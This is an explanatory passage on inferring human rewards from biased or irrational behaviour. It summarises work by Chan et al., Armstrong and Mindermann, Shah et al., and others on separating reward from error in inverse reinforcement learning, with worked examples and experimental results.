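*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about their rewards. In one example, a person near a hole can try for one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about their values. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

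For example, suppose two prizes are worth 1 and 4 points, and the observer doesn't know which is where. Going for either prize brings a 50% chance of falling and losing 10 points, while moving away scores 0. The larger prize is then worth −3 on average, so a person who judges the risk correctly moves away. An optimist who thinks the chance of falling is only 10% values the larger prize at 2.6 and the smaller at −0.1, so goes for the larger, and the observer can learn where it is from that single choice.

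The observer benefits from the person's optimism only if they know about it. An observer who assumed that the person judged the risk correctly would conclude that the prize was worth more than 10. Some biases destroy information even when the observer fully understands them. The one-step planner in the park ignores the reward for leaving the rose garden, so the observer can learn nothing about that reward from the planner's choices at the gate.

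As with random mistakes, the information comes from a known relation between reward and error.

### Behaviour does not separate reward from error

People have many biases, so it would be convenient to learn the error model from behaviour along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

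"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" represents a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

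For a walker who always takes C, these pairs all fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and takes C | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else |
| Plans sensibly, with ordinary human lapses | A reward that includes shade |
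| Does the opposite of the planner in the row above | The negative of the reward in the row above |

Watching the person in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because an unrestricted planner can behave in any way in any environment. The resulting loss can also be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

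The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument against this remedy has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy with one more instruction, "apply p to R". So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
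2. The first three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Turning the sensible pair into the last one only means reversing two signs, so those two are almost equally simple.

The result requires a programming language that can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. But someone could design a language that gives any chosen pair a one-character name.

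It remains a conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The argument for it is that a realistic planner has to specify many facts about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of this bias would have to include its strength for each good and each person. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and within one person over time, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy alone does not determine these judgements.

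Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still be a poor guide, because the sensible reward and its exact opposite are almost equally simple. An observer relying on simplicity would learn nothing useful, since they could not tell whether the walker wants something or wants to avoid it.

In practice, people regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a system needs some built in because it can't learn them from observation. One strong normative assumption in the softmax rule is that people choose better options more often.

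### Learning the errors with a few assumptions

Shah and colleagues ask which assumptions would be enough to learn a person's reward in practice. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because a person who always minimises the opposite reward also plans consistently. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

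Each assumption leads to an algorithm. The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy.

If the rewards are known for some tasks, the algorithm first trains the network on the rewards and behaviour from those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward in each new task until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The hope is that the network stays near its starting point.

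The tests used 8,000 demonstrated policies on random 14 × 14 grids. The six simulated people were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. Each also had a version with softmax noise. The table gives the reward obtained by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Every column uses the same kind of network.

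| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume softmax | Learn from known rewards | Learn, starting from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

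Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model. The gain was largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters when the observer knew some rewards.

Without noise, however, biases did surprisingly little harm, and assuming optimality worked about as well for most of the biased demonstrators as for the optimal one. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, and that going there and staying is then a nearly perfect plan. These grids may therefore understate how much harm biases do in other tasks.

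Replacing the network with an exact planner built for an optimal demonstrator raised the result for that demonstrator to 98.1%. In their abstract, the researchers write that the loss from using a network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. That holds when the exact planner suits the demonstrator, but on the noisy version of the same demonstrator, the exact planner scored 8.7%. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below both learning methods.

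Armstrong and Mindermann's problem appeared in the experiment when the network and the rewards were trained together from scratch, without starting from an optimal planner. The inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, yet this version best predicted the demonstrators' actions on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

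Shah and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also doubtful, as they acknowledge, because someone may be careful with money but careless with time. They conclude that systems will need a compromise between learning biases from data and using what psychologists already know about them.

### Watching someone who is still learning

The methods described so far treat a person's errors as fixed, but people improve with practice. A newcomer to the park may try all three routes before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not the rewards the learner receives.

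The first assumption is only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best but nothing about the others. The proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This learner has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others 0, and also if all the actions are worth the same, so the observer can't tell the two cases apart however long it watches.

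Finding the best action is easy under this assumption. The observer estimates a reward of 1 for the learner's most recent action and 0 for every other action. In a repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent acting on this estimate copies the learner one step late, so it loses at most 1 point more in total than the learner does. Because the agent only imitates the learner, this method doesn't reveal what the learner would want if the best action were no longer available.

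The observer can learn more from a learner who applies the softmax rule, with a known β, to reward estimates that gradually become accurate. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action so far and uses logarithms to turn the frequencies into rewards, as if the learner had known the rewards from the start. Early exploration distorts the counts, but its share of the data shrinks over time.

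Suppose a walker with w = 2 and β = 1 spends 30 walks trying the routes equally often and then follows the softmax rule exactly. B's true lead over A is 2 points. If the walker takes each route about as often as expected, the observer estimates that lead as 1.3 points after 100 walks and 1.9 after 1,000. An observer who knew when the exploring ended could drop those 30 walks and get a more accurate estimate sooner.

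Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this method, both for a repeated choice and for tasks with several states. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error per step goes to zero. The bounds divide by the lowest action probability, so they become weak when some action is very rare, and a walker with w = 10 in the park example would make them almost useless.

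The paper contains no experiments, and two of its main questions are still conjectures. Its softmax learner is also an idealisation. According to the paper, people with limited abilities may never estimate the value of their actions perfectly, however long they practise.

### Bounding the errors instead of modelling them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* bounds how far people fall short of optimal behaviour instead of modelling how they err. When there are several demonstrators, each has their own bound ε, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set of rewards.

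Suppose nobody in a group performs well because each person knows only one shortcut. A model fitted to their pooled data tends to assign high reward to what most people do, which is to walk past most of the shortcuts. Each person's bound instead excludes rewards under which that person would have done too badly, and different people's bounds exclude different rewards.

The paper gives two guarantees, both of which require that the declared bounds don't exclude the true reward. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally with small bounds. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's bound must exclude it. That bound must be tight, meaning that the demonstrator's shortfall under a suitable correct reward is almost as large as the declared maximum.

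The experiments tested the shortcut example on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one portal. The error is how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When later demonstrators knew more portals, and the last knew all 20, the new method's error reached 0.002 and the maximum entropy method's reached 0.330.

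A second experiment trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five software tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The learned score was higher for the fully correct answer than for a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because most of its data showed demonstrators using tools wrongly.

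These demonstrators made the kind of error that makes pooled fitting fail, and the maximum entropy method in the grid world used β = 1 for everyone instead of fitted values. The results show that bounds can succeed where a model of random error fails, but they don't show how often real groups of people make errors of this kind.

The bounds are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because they limit how irrational each person is assumed to be, and that limit can't be inferred from behaviour alone. When nobody knows the right values, the paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. That check needs an independent measure of a good result, such as tasks with known rewards.
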